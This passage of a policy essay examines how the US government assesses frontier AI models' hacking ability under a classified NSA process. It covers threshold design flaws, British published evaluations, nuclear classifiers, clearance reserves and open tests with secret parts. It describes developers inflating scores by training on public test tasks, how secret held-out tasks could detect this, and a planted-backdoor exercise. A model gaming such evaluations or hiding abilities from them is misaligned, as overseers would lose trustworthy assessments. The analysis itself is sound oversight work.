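| How companies submit models and choose partners | No, unless the text includes details of the tests |

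A seven-page framework could contain the threshold but is too short for a usable set of hacking tasks. Officials could black out a number and release the rest. De Mooy wants them to publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review and the standard of evidence, so that a developer can predict before a training run ends whether its model will be covered.

Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst quoted in the LessWrong commentary, noted that AI companies routinely publish results on biological and hacking risks without disclosing the test questions. He proposed that the NSA build a private test and let anyone submit a model to it. The agency would have to limit how often each developer could submit, because a company that received a score after every small change could learn to raise its score without seeing the questions.

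### The NSA as author, judge and user

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that because the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it, nobody with the necessary expertise is in a position to catch errors. It suggests adding outside assessors.

This slightly overstates the NSA's independence. The Treasury and CISA share the job of building the benchmark, and the director must consult other officials before deciding. Someone at CISA could notice that a test is too easy, but these agencies would be checking their own work, and CISA had recently lost about a third of its staff. The order does not require a review by anyone who had no part in designing the benchmark.

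The NSA is also a customer. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August, "We want access to all the models." A low threshold would bring more models into the 30-day preview, so the agency would gain from setting it too low. This conflict of interest may be modest, because the NSA can get models in other ways. The agency already uses Mythos experimentally under a special exception, despite Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. No public evidence suggests that the conflict has influenced a decision.

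The companies could provide a better check, since they know their models well and employ many specialists. A company that sees a surprising score can compare it with its own tests. But Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, pointed out that most staff at these companies don't have clearances. If the threshold is secret, the researchers training a model may not know whether the order applies to it, and the few people who do know may not understand how the model works.

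Companies also have little reason to report mistakes in their favor. If the threshold is too low, a developer with a harmless model will complain about the delay, but if it is too high, a developer can release a dangerous model without waiting for review. Developers are least likely to report this second kind of mistake, which is also the most likely to endanger the public.

### How a threshold can go wrong

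For example, a benchmark might have 100 hacking tasks. Officials would give a model one attempt at each, and the model would become covered if it solved at least 50.

Model A always solves 25 of the tasks, never solves another 25, and has a 30 percent chance per attempt of solving each of the remaining 50. Its expected score is 25 + (50 × 0.3) = 40, which is below the threshold. Model B always solves 55 tasks and never solves the other 45, so the rule covers it.

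A real attacker can often try again. If attempts are independent, Model A's chance of solving one of its uncertain tasks at least once in ten attempts is:

1 − (1 − 0.3)^10 ≈ 0.97

| Model | Solved in one attempt | Solved within ten attempts | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | About 74 | No |
| B | 55 | 55 | Yes |

The rule flags the less dangerous model and clears the other one. Model A would have an advantage wherever an attacker can easily try again and failures don't alert the defenders. Kimi K3's results, described earlier, show that the difference matters in practice. It completed the simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, so a test with a single attempt would have had about a 90 percent chance of missing this ability.

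The NSA's specialists probably know to allow repeated attempts, and nothing public suggests that they have failed to do so. If they had, an outside statistician could spot the mistake from a one-sentence description of the procedure, without seeing a task or knowing the pass mark. As long as the procedure is secret, someone with access would have to notice the mistake.

Officials could also miss a large gain in hacking ability that builds up over several small updates. Sacks told journalists that the order should apply only to models with a meaningful jump in hacking ability, such as Mythos, and not to small updates. According to the LessWrong commentary, the order's text may not support this reading. If officials do use such a rule, and a review requires, for example, a 50 percent improvement over the previous model, four updates of 15 percent each would make a model about 75 percent better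 without triggering a review. Officials could avoid this by comparing each model with the last one they reviewed, but outsiders can't tell whether they do.

A fixed threshold has the opposite problem, because almost every new model will eventually pass it as models improve, and the label will no longer distinguish the unusually dangerous ones. Ball suspected that officials were classifying the process partly because they couldn't agree on anything better than a limit on computing power. He was guessing, on the day of the order or soon after, and the government has released nothing that would let anyone check his guess.

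Other, more ordinary errors could make a model look safer than it is. The grading software might reject a valid attack that its developers had not foreseen, or officials might test the model without the tools a hacker would give it. People who use public benchmarks regularly report such errors to the developers.

### Publishing results in Britain

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. Unlike the new American process, it regularly publishes its results.

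In April 2026, for example, the institute published an evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the general public because of its hacking ability. The test was the same kind of 32-step simulated attack that the institute later gave K3. Mythos completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and got through 22 steps on average. The institute noted that the test network had no active defenders, so the result did not show that Mythos could break into a well-protected company.

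Readers can learn from this how many attempts the model had, how far it got and why the test might mislead. They can also see that the institute allowed for the error in the example above. The institute did not have to publish instructions for the attack, and Anthropic still controlled who could use the model.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the NSA. The British institute publishes research and advice, but its scores do not trigger a formal label, so developers have less reason to aim for a particular number. It also depends on companies for access, chooses what to publish, and withholds details that could help attackers. But its reports show that a government can publish useful findings about a dangerous model without publishing the test.

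Britain also spends far more on this work. CAISI, now called CAISSI, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News. Greater openness alone would not give the American center enough staff to produce evaluations as quickly as the British one.

The June order could also make the British institute's work harder. The LessWrong commentary points out that the government gets 30 days of exclusive access before other trusted partners, and that this could shut out the British institute and METR. If so, the experts most able to notice an American mistake might not see the model until the preview was over.

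American agencies still produce open tests. In October the data company Scale AI published a benchmark for chemistry risks through a partnership with CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). In July the center's parent agency, NIST, introduced a platform that grades models on data it provides only for that purpose, Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. This is closer to Hammond's proposal than to the NSA's process.

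### Detecting dangerous nuclear questions

The Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after American nuclear weapons, has tested AI on a subject where secrecy is unavoidable. Its work with Anthropic suggests how a government and a company can share knowledge without revealing all their secrets.

NNSA's specialists knew which questions would suggest that someone was trying to build a weapon, but they could not publish a full explanation and had no access to Anthropic's user conversations. Anthropic knew how people talk to its Claude models and how to build a classifier, software that sorts conversations into categories, but its staff couldn't reliably judge which technical questions were dangerous. For example, a question about uranium enrichment could come from a student, a reactor engineer or a bomb maker.

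The agency began testing Claude in a classified setting in 2024. It then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that was not too sensitive to share. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier. The company did not want to hand over its users' conversations, so it tested the classifier on several hundred artificial questions. In August 2025 it reported that the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the dangerous questions and flagged none of the harmless ones.

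The classifier had a perfect score on the harmless test questions, but in real use it wrongly flagged some conversations about current events when nuclear issues in the Middle East were in the news. Anthropic found that it could identify these conversations as harmless by having another system review groups of flagged conversations together.

Even a small error rate matters on this scale. Suppose a million people ask about nuclear topics and 100 of them are dangerous. A classifier that caught 95 percent of the dangerous people but wrongly flagged one harmless person in a thousand would produce 95 correct warnings and about 1,000 false ones. An agency with expertise in weapons but no knowledge of ordinary users would have trouble predicting this result.

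In the nuclear work, the agency told the company enough for it to act, and the company could report what happened when it did. The June order lets officials decide whether to tell a developer that much. The NSA could find a serious weakness in a model and tell the developer only that the model is covered, in which case the developer would know to restrict access but not what to fix.

Nuclear weapons are also an easier subject for this kind of cooperation than hacking. The basic physics has been settled for decades, so a list of warning signs can stay useful for years. Hacking techniques change constantly, and the same question can come from an attacker or from someone repairing a flaw. The NSA would have to update its advice to companies much more often, and it would sometimes have good reason to keep a flaw secret because it was using it against a foreign government.

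### Gaps that publication would not close

The framework covers only proprietary models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities. The White House told major developers in August that the framework would not include open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. An American company could therefore release an open-weight model without the government's 30-day preview, even if the model could hack as well as a proprietary one that went through it. Officials could test the open-weight model after its release, but by then nobody could withdraw it. Excluding these models is a policy choice, and publishing the benchmark would not change it.

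The government may also be losing people who know how to do the tests. According to NIST, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased advanced models. Gizmodo reported that some officials thought the June order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The administration had hired and fired one CAISI director within days in April, and the next left after a few months. Sen. Budd's office (2026) praised the NSA's cybersecurity expertise and CAISI's relationships with companies, and asked that the two work together. Replacing CAISI's experienced staff with a new team could lead to more mistakes, even if everyone on that team has a clearance.

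The hardest gap to close concerns models that companies use only internally. Under the order, the government previews a model shortly before the company releases it to trusted partners. A developer that uses its best model to write software and do AI research, and never plans to release it, would not reach that point. It could ask officials to look at the model during development, but the order does not require it to.

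CAISI's 40 evaluations show that companies at least sometimes give the government unreleased models, and Anthropic told outsiders about Mythos while holding the model back. But a model that a company submits just before release is different from one it has been using privately for half a year.

If the length of software tasks that models can handle doubles every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, a 30-day preview lets the government see models that can do tasks about 20 percent longer than public models can. A model six months ahead of public ones would handle tasks about three times as long. This rough calculation assumes that companies' private models improve at the same rate as public ones, which outsiders cannot check.

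Even if no customer ever used it, such a model could find flaws in other companies' software, take harmful actions on the internet, or speed up the development of its successors. Anyone who stole it could use it without the developer's permission. The government would be judging American AI without having seen the most capable models.

This gap comes from commercial confidentiality and the lack of a legal duty to report, not from clearances or classification. The developer knows what the model can do, and no government secrecy rule stops it from telling officials. The government's ability to keep secrets may even help, because the order promises to protect developers' intellectual property, and a company is more likely to share an unreleased model with an agency that it trusts not to leak it.

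Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI wants the law to require companies to report serious incidents, and wants the government to see more of how they use models internally. In September, Trump instead asked the leading companies to undertake "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. By early November, his administration had not explained how it would check whether they did.

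## Clearing more experts or working without clearances

The government could clear more AI experts, or it could arrange its work so that fewer people need clearances. Clearing more experts would mostly help where vetting has kept out someone who knew a fact the government lacked. Working in the open would do more to correct the neglect of public information and to expose mistakes in tests. Neither approach would do much to bring together facts divided among people who already hold clearances, and neither would make companies reveal the models they use only internally.

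The best design for routine assessment of AI models is probably an open test with a secret part. Officials would hide only the sensitive tasks, so experts without clearances could check the rest for mistakes. A reserve of cleared experts is better suited to emergencies.

### A reserve cleared in advance

LawAI's study of emergency hiring offers the most detailed plan for clearing more people, a National AI Reserve Corps. A program office in an executive agency would recruit specialists from companies, universities, research centers and nonprofits, and start their clearances at once. Recruits would stay in their ordinary jobs until the office called them up. If hackers were using a stolen AI model against power companies, people who understood that kind of model could start work within days.

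LawAI compares four places to put the office. The White House has prestige, but its programs are vulnerable when priorities shift, and it has few operational staff. The Energy Department has many scientists, but emergencies aren't its main job. Homeland Security has the legal powers to handle emergencies, but it has other priorities. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, understands AI but has little experience with crises.

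Former officials warned LawAI that civilian reserves tend to coordinate poorly because their members come from different institutions and may not know who is in charge. LawAI therefore suggests joint exercises, perhaps twice a year, which the office could hold alongside major AI conferences.

The clearances themselves would be cheap. A first Top Secret clearance costs an agency more than $5,000, so clearing 300 reservists would cost at least $1.5 million. If each trained for ten days a year at an annual salary rate of $163,000, pay would add about $1.9 million a year. Office staff, secure rooms and real deployments would cost more.

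Conflicts of interest are a bigger obstacle than money. Reservists would be special government employees, but federal criminal law still forbids such employees to work substantially on a matter that would directly and predictably affect their employer's finances. An Anthropic researcher could not help decide whether the NSA should label an Anthropic model, and OpenAI might object if she were asked to examine one of its models. LawAI suggests keeping reservists away from certain information and granting waivers in particular cases. The reserve would have fewer such conflicts when working on a foreign model or an attack on a power grid.

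Contracts can avoid some of these problems, because the ethics rules mostly don't apply to contractors' employees. An agency can sign an open-ended contract with several companies in advance and order work from their cleared staff later. Setting one up usually takes several months or more, but experts told LawAI that each later order takes weeks, or two months at most. Contractors may not do work reserved for officials, such as directing federal employees. The government might also pay a high price, because a few companies dominate some kinds of AI expertise.

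A reserve would still exclude noncitizens, whom LawAI's proposals do not address. It would also depend on employers, who may be least willing to lend specialists during a crisis because they would need them too.

An unannounced exercise would test whether the reserve works. The office could hide a backdoor in a copy of an AI model and give it to two teams, one of reservists and one of existing government staff. It would record how many reservists turned up, how long each team took to start and whether each team found the backdoor. The office would need to run several exercises, since a team might succeed once by luck.

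### The reserve the government has begun

The White House's June 2026 memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered something similar. Section 5(b) told the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which manages the federal workforce, to "initiate efforts" within 120 days to establish an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of people outside government. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) promised "top non-governmental experts." The deadline fell around the start of October, but OPM could meet it without recruiting anyone because it only had to initiate efforts.

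On December 1, OPM briefly published a draft recruitment page for the reserve. *Trump team accidentally leaks website for DOGE style AI emergency* (Wolfram, 2026) relays the Washington Sun's report, which was based on screenshots. An OPM spokesperson told the Sun that staff had published the page in error. Volunteers would keep their jobs, advise the Defense Department during emergencies, and explain where advanced models are reliable and where they fail, but they would not advise on matters tied to their own employers. OPM was still working out the conflict-of-interest rules with federal ethics officials.

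The Sun reported that applicants must be US citizens with security clearances. If that means clearances they already hold, the reserve would list people the government could already have called, and would do almost nothing about the experts whom vetting keeps out. Most employees of AI companies have no clearance, as Dean Ball pointed out, and LawAI's plan depended on the government sponsoring them. If applicants only need to be able to get a clearance, the plan is much closer to LawAI's. OPM should decide which requirement applies before it recruits anyone.

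Critics doubt that part-time help is enough. Dan Meyer, a lawyer who spoke to the Sun about the ethics rules for unpaid advisers, said, "It has been tried, and it has been difficult." Loren DeJonge Schulman of the Federation of American Scientists called for more than a "band aid" of outside advisers, since agencies need their own skilled staff to spot weaknesses. She has a point, because an agency has to notice a problem before it can call the reserve. Small Wars Journal (2026) had already called the idea "novel and untested" in June, and named clearance times, intellectual property and private-sector pay as its main difficulties.

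OPM's other program for technologists, the US Tech Force, gives some idea of what to expect. It places engineers in agencies for limited tours and aims to hire 1,000 people a year. LawAI's *US Tech Force* predicted delays from slow clearances, and friction because OPM recruits the fellows but other agencies have to hire and pay for them. *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks* (Robles, 2026) reported that the program had brought in about 500 engineers by mid-November 2026. OPM can evidently recruit technical staff in the hundreds, but it's unclear from that total how many of them do classified work or know much about frontier models.

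Private organizations are also trying to get people into government faster. In June, Horizon, which places experts in federal offices, announced an AI Rapid Response Fellowship for people with technical or policy experience who could start as soon as possible. Like other new staff, fellows without clearances can do only unclassified work until they get them. It is therefore fairer to judge such a program by when fellows start the work their offices wanted them for, which can be long after their first day.

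### Faster vetting

LawAI also wants a separate track that moves AI specialists to the front of the clearance queue. Agencies would run security and suitability reviews at the same time, accept one another's clearances and grant more interim clearances that allow useful work. One interviewee said the Pentagon had recently moved toward issuing them in days or weeks.

A priority track for AI specialists would barely slow other applicants. If 500 specialists applied in a year, they would account for 0.025 percent of the roughly 2 million investigations that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) conducts. At $5,000 each, their investigations would cost $2.5 million, plus the extra cost of priority processing.

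DCSA is also using AI in background checks. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes an official who said that the software makes "little tiny decisions" and then brings them to a person. But investigations for high-risk jobs still averaged 82 days that quarter, so "months to hours" probably describes parts of the work or selected cases. Faster investigations also would not shorten adjudication, which is now the longer stage for contractors.

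LawAI recommends that agencies apply consistent standards to past drug use and count it against applicants for a shorter time. Some agencies often treat use within the past 365 days as disqualifying. Alternatively, LawAI suggests letting an agency waive past use if it documents that it needs the person's skills for an urgent task and that the benefit clearly outweighs the risk. The law bars waivers for current users and addicts. LawAI's plan would make officials weigh applicants' skills, which the 13 guidelines normally leave out.

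The government could test the faster track fairly with a lottery. If 200 AI specialists wanted a place and there was room for 100, it could draw names and leave the others in the ordinary queue. After a year, it could compare how many in each group were doing classified work and how many had withdrawn. If both groups withdrew at about the same rate, the wait was not driving people away. The lottery could not measure the faster track's effect on noncitizens or on people who don't apply because of the investigation.

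### Staying current and speaking in public

An expert who leaves an AI company for a two-year government tour may have outdated knowledge of models by the end of it. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about a hundredfold in two years. She can still read public papers, but companies keep many training methods private. Reservists avoid this problem because they continue to work on new models in their regular jobs, but those jobs also create a conflict of interest.

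A reservist may also be less likely to develop the contempt for outsiders that Ellsberg described, because she spends most of the year among people without clearances. But Ellsberg thought officials needed two or three years of reading secrets to learn how often the secrets were wrong, so someone who reads them for ten days a year might stay impressed for much longer. Nobody seems to have tested either possibility.

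Cleared experts can still teach, give talks and write. According to LawAI, special government employees face fewer limits than regular staff on accepting outside pay for such work, which should appeal to academics. But a cleared researcher also has to keep secrets out of what she says. If she has seen the NSA's hacking tasks, she may avoid discussing hacking tests at all, because she can't always remember whether she learned a fact at work or from a public paper.

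Another rule permanently bars former officials, including special government employees, from representing anyone before the government on a specific matter they handled there. MIT's lawyers have interpreted it to mean that a returning professor can't work on the same matter at the university. LawAI thinks this interpretation may be overcautious, but an employer's caution still affects who volunteers for government work.

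Limits on what cleared experts may say could weaken outside criticism of the government. Suppose 40 people in the country can judge whether a hacking test is any good, and the government clears 25 of them. The government's own test should improve, but only 15 people could still criticize it freely, and they would know less about it. Officials could preserve some of that criticism by telling cleared experts in writing which topics they may discuss.

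### Who should handle open sources

The other approach is to do more of the work where no one needs a clearance. American agencies have debated this for decades, mostly under the name of open-source intelligence. They have collected foreign broadcasts and print since 1941 through a service that is now the CIA's Open Source Enterprise.

*Debating How the IC Should Approach Open Source Intelligence* (Pulju, 2024), a report in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, summarizes a June 2024 meeting where two dozen practitioners from government and industry compared ways of organizing open-source intelligence work. They all agreed that the agencies make too little use of public information. Jason Barrett, the senior official responsible for open-source intelligence across the intelligence community, said public information could satisfy 60 to 70 percent of the government's intelligence requirements,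 and a Defense Intelligence Agency official suggested as much as 80 percent. Both men run open-source programs, which may bias their estimates. The share of requirements is also a poor guide to importance, since the remaining fifth could include the plans of China's leaders.

Four speakers each made the case for a different design:

| Design | Cost and staff | Clearances | Main objections |
|---|---|---|---|
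| Keep the work inside each agency | More money and people than now | All staff, as now | Agencies can divert the money and staff to secret collection |
| New agency within the intelligence community | Over $1 billion, 2,000 to 3,000 people | Most staff would have none | Long, disruptive start; overlap with existing offices |
| Nonprofit consortium of companies and agencies | About $20 million to run; 20 to 30 private staff and a few officials | Few | Little effect if it stays small |
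| Buy most of it from companies | Fewer officials, more money | Few | Savings may disappear into profits; government loses its own experts |

Emily Harding, of the think tank CSIS, argued for keeping the present arrangement but giving it more money and a stronger leader. She thought a new agency would be disruptive and no more likely to get adequate funds. William Usher, a former CIA official, argued that a separate agency was the surest way to secure enough money for open-source work, build a large skilled staff and give that work a strong influence on how the intelligence community meets its requirements. His agency could approve or redirect other agencies' open-source work, as the NSA does for intercepted communications. Sam Gordy, whose firm, Janes, sells open-source intelligence, argued for buying it from companies.

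An independent agency outside the intelligence community would go further, because none of its staff would need a clearance. This is consistent with Jennifer Sims's view that work without a need for secrecy belongs outside the spy agencies. The agency would have a large advantage in AI if its founding law allowed it to employ noncitizens, because it could hire a Chinese machine learning researcher to read DeepSeek's papers the week they appear. Usher's agency could also avoid most clearances, but it would still belong to a community with a strong habit of secrecy.

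Independence would have drawbacks. An agency outside the intelligence community would have no authority over how the spy agencies use public information, and its analysts would never learn that an intercept contradicted their report. Suppose they estimated from a public paper that a Chinese laboratory had 2,000 chips, while an NSA intercept suggested 20,000. Someone with a clearance would have to combine the two estimates, and the independent agency could go on publishing the lower figure.

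### Practitioners' doubts

Several government data buyers at the roundtable doubted that reorganizing would save money. Randy Nixon, the director of the Open Source Enterprise, and his Defense Intelligence Agency counterpart said they already couldn't afford all the commercial data their colleagues wanted, and that earlier attempts to cut prices by buying centrally had mostly failed. Buying from companies might cost more, since the government would pay for broadcasts and newspapers that it now collects itself.

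Nobody expected the total intelligence budget to rise, so money for open sources would have to come from secret collection. No one at the meeting seriously proposed a cut. Pulju thought it more likely that other offices would go on covering the same subjects.

Security worried some participants more than cost did. Asking an uncleared team about a subject reveals that the government is interested in it. One participant replied that anyone could guess the government's priorities in about ten minutes. That is plausible for a subject like Chinese AI, but less so for a question about one engineer or one shipment of chips. Others feared that foreign governments would arrest private researchers as spies, or hide their data once they noticed someone collecting it. Uncleared open-source officers also can't coordinate with spies who are interested in the same target, as cleared officers can.

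Public information may also become scarcer. China has been restricting access to its data, and Russia banned personal phones at the front in Ukraine in July 2024 after reports that outsiders were using phone data to track battles. An agency that relied on Chinese companies publishing their work as openly as DeepSeek does would be less useful if they stopped.

The roundtable's most useful evidence for AI was about analysts' habits. One participant said most analysts gravitate to secret reports and lack the language skills and expertise to make full use of public ones. Another said the citation templates for the president's daily briefing encourage analysts to list only a few sources, and favor formally distributed reports, which are usually secret. An analyst who relied on 30 Chinese web pages and one intercept may cite only the intercept. Readers then conclude that the analysis came from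 the secret source, which reinforces the habit.

Changing the template would cost almost nothing. The agencies could try it on a randomly chosen half of their briefing items and check whether those items cite more public sources and contain more accurate forecasts than the rest. If citations increased but accuracy did not, that would mean analysts had added sources without changing their analysis.

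Nixon also observed that new officials tend to want secret reports at first, but want them less as they learn when they need them. This fits the later part of Ellsberg's story, in which officials discover the limits of secrets. It suggests that the government should show officials the best public evidence in their first months, when they are most likely to ignore it.

A small team could test this approach without the expense of building a new agency. Usher's figures of $1 billion for 2,500 people work out to about $400,000 a person, including the data they buy, so a team of ten would cost about $4 million a year. It could publish monthly forecasts about foreign AI companies, such as when a laboratory would release its next model and how it would score on a given test. Cleared analysts would secretly record their own forecasts on the same questions. If the open team did as well for a year,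 the government would have a good reason to expand it. If the cleared analysts did much better, the government would have learned which questions require secret information.

### Outside assessors for secret tests

In October 2026, the Federation of American Scientists proposed a compromise for the classified testing of American models. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centers, which are private organizations that work mainly for the government, as outside assessors of the evaluation standards. The candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and parts of MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses and Carnegie Mellon University. Their agreements with the government restrict their other work, so they don't depend on money from AI companies. Cleared officials would still make the final decision, as they do when outside firms assess cloud services for federal use.

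The federation considers the cost manageable because these centers already have contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. That is plausible, and LawAI lists centers such as MITRE among the outside organizations with essential expertise in AI security. But assessors would add time to a preview that lasts up to 30 days.

The proposal limits the companies' influence better than the government's. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so a center that depends on Defense Department contracts would be checking the work of one of the department's own agencies. The center might hesitate to report that the threshold was badly designed. Congress could reduce this problem by having another department pay for the assessment and by receiving the findings itself.

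The assessors would need clearances, so the plan would still exclude people without them. It would mainly help with tests that nobody outside the small group of authors can check.

The federation also wants NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, to publish criteria for the trusted partners who get early access to covered models. Eligibility would depend on what an organization does. If evaluating AI models counted as a qualifying function, the nonprofit METR could apply and try to find errors that officials had missed. If only running critical infrastructure counted, a power company could qualify but METR could not. Publishing the criteria would require few resources and reveal nothing about the tests, but some companies would still complain about who qualified.

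Officials could test the assessors by planting 20 flaws in a copy of the benchmark, such as allowing each model only one attempt or using a grading program that rejects valid attacks. A research center would examine the full copy, while experts without clearances would see only a two-page description of the procedure. If the center found 15 flaws and the NSA's own reviewers found 5, outside assessment would be worth paying for. If the uncleared experts found 12 from the description alone, there would be a strong case for publishing the procedure.

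### Open tests with a secret part

The government could instead publish most of a test and keep some tasks secret. In a hacking test, the public tasks could use flaws that software makers have already fixed, as the British and American test of Kimi K3 did with known flaws in Chrome. The secret tasks would cover techniques the NSA does not want to reveal. Anyone could inspect the method, criticize the grading and rerun the public part.

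The secret part would also show whether a developer had trained its model on the public tasks. Suppose officials write 200 tasks and choose 50 at random to keep secret, so that the two sets are equally hard on average. A model solves 120 of the 150 public tasks, or 80 percent, and 25 of the 50 secret ones, or 50 percent. The standard error of the difference is:

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 150 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 50) ≈ 0.08

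The gap is 30 points, with a margin of error of about 15, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. If officials had kept only 10 tasks secret and the model had solved 5 of them, the margin would be about 32 points, and they could not rule out chance. The secret part can therefore be a small share of the test, but it still needs several dozen tasks.

Random selection works only for tasks that officials would be willing to publish. The NSA's most sensitive tasks would probably be harder than the rest, so a lower score on them would not prove that a developer had cheated. Officials would therefore need two secret sets, one to detect training on the test and one to cover sensitive techniques.

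The main drawback is that officials would have to keep writing new tasks, because developers will sooner or later train on the public ones and the secret ones may leak. Published tasks would also help a hostile group practice. For chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, that danger is serious enough that officials should keep the tasks secret and publish only the method and general results.

NSPM-11 leaves some room for this approach. It gave the Pentagon, the NSA and the director of national intelligence 120 days to produce standard methods for testing AI used in national security, which White House officials would review "prior to publication, where appropriate." The methods are for AI systems the government itself uses, but similar ones could apply to the models it assesses.

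An open test would let foreign researchers and unvetted Americans help with most of the work, excluding them only from the secret tasks. To see whether the secret tasks were worth the trouble, officials could score every model submitted during a year twice, once with those tasks and once without. If the secret tasks changed the decision on one of 20 models, the NSA could explain in a classified report to Congress why that one mattered. If they changed eight decisions, the defenders of secret testing would be largely right.

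### The problem that most remedies miss

The remedies differ most in which kind of blind spot they address:

| Remedy | Vetting excludes experts | Compartments divide facts | Analysts discount public sources | Nobody checks secret results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve and faster vetting | Helps with citizens | Little effect | Little effect | Adds a few checkers |
| Open-source agency | Helps, especially if it can hire noncitizens | May add another division | Helps | Helps with models anyone can download |
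| Outside assessors | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect | Helps |
| Open test with a secret part | Helps | Helps with the public part | Some help | Helps most |

Proposals to clear more experts or work without clearances do the least about compartments, although compartments played a part in the September 11 failure, the best-documented case of secrecy doing harm. A newly cleared reservist would still see only what an official decided she needed. In an emergency, she might help test a model without learning that another agency had caught foreign hackers using it.

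NSPM-11 has one measure that could help, an order for the national security agencies to begin joint exchanges of AI data and models, accessible from several separate secure networks. Getting a test result from an exchange would be easier than requesting it from another agency. But the exchanges are meant for applications the agencies share, and the memorandum does not extend them to intelligence reports about foreign laboratories.

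LawAI's cheapest proposal might also help a little. Each agency would list its AI specialists, with their clearances and skills, and report the list to OPM. An analyst with a puzzling piece of training code could then learn that a colleague at another agency, already cleared to the same level, had worked on similar code. She would still need permission to show him hers.

A more direct remedy would be a small team with access to every compartment that concerns foreign AI. Five people could compare the reports on chips, staff and training methods, and write estimates that officials could share more widely. Salaries would cost little, but a spy who recruited one member would learn almost everything the team knew. The agencies could limit that risk by giving the team findings without the names of sources, as the 9/11 Commission recommended for reports in general.

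Such a team could run for a year alongside the existing arrangement. Each office would write its estimate first, and the team would then record whether combining evidence from the different compartments changed it. If only one or two estimates out of 50 changed, the compartments were probably doing little harm to judgments about AI, and the agencies could disband the team.
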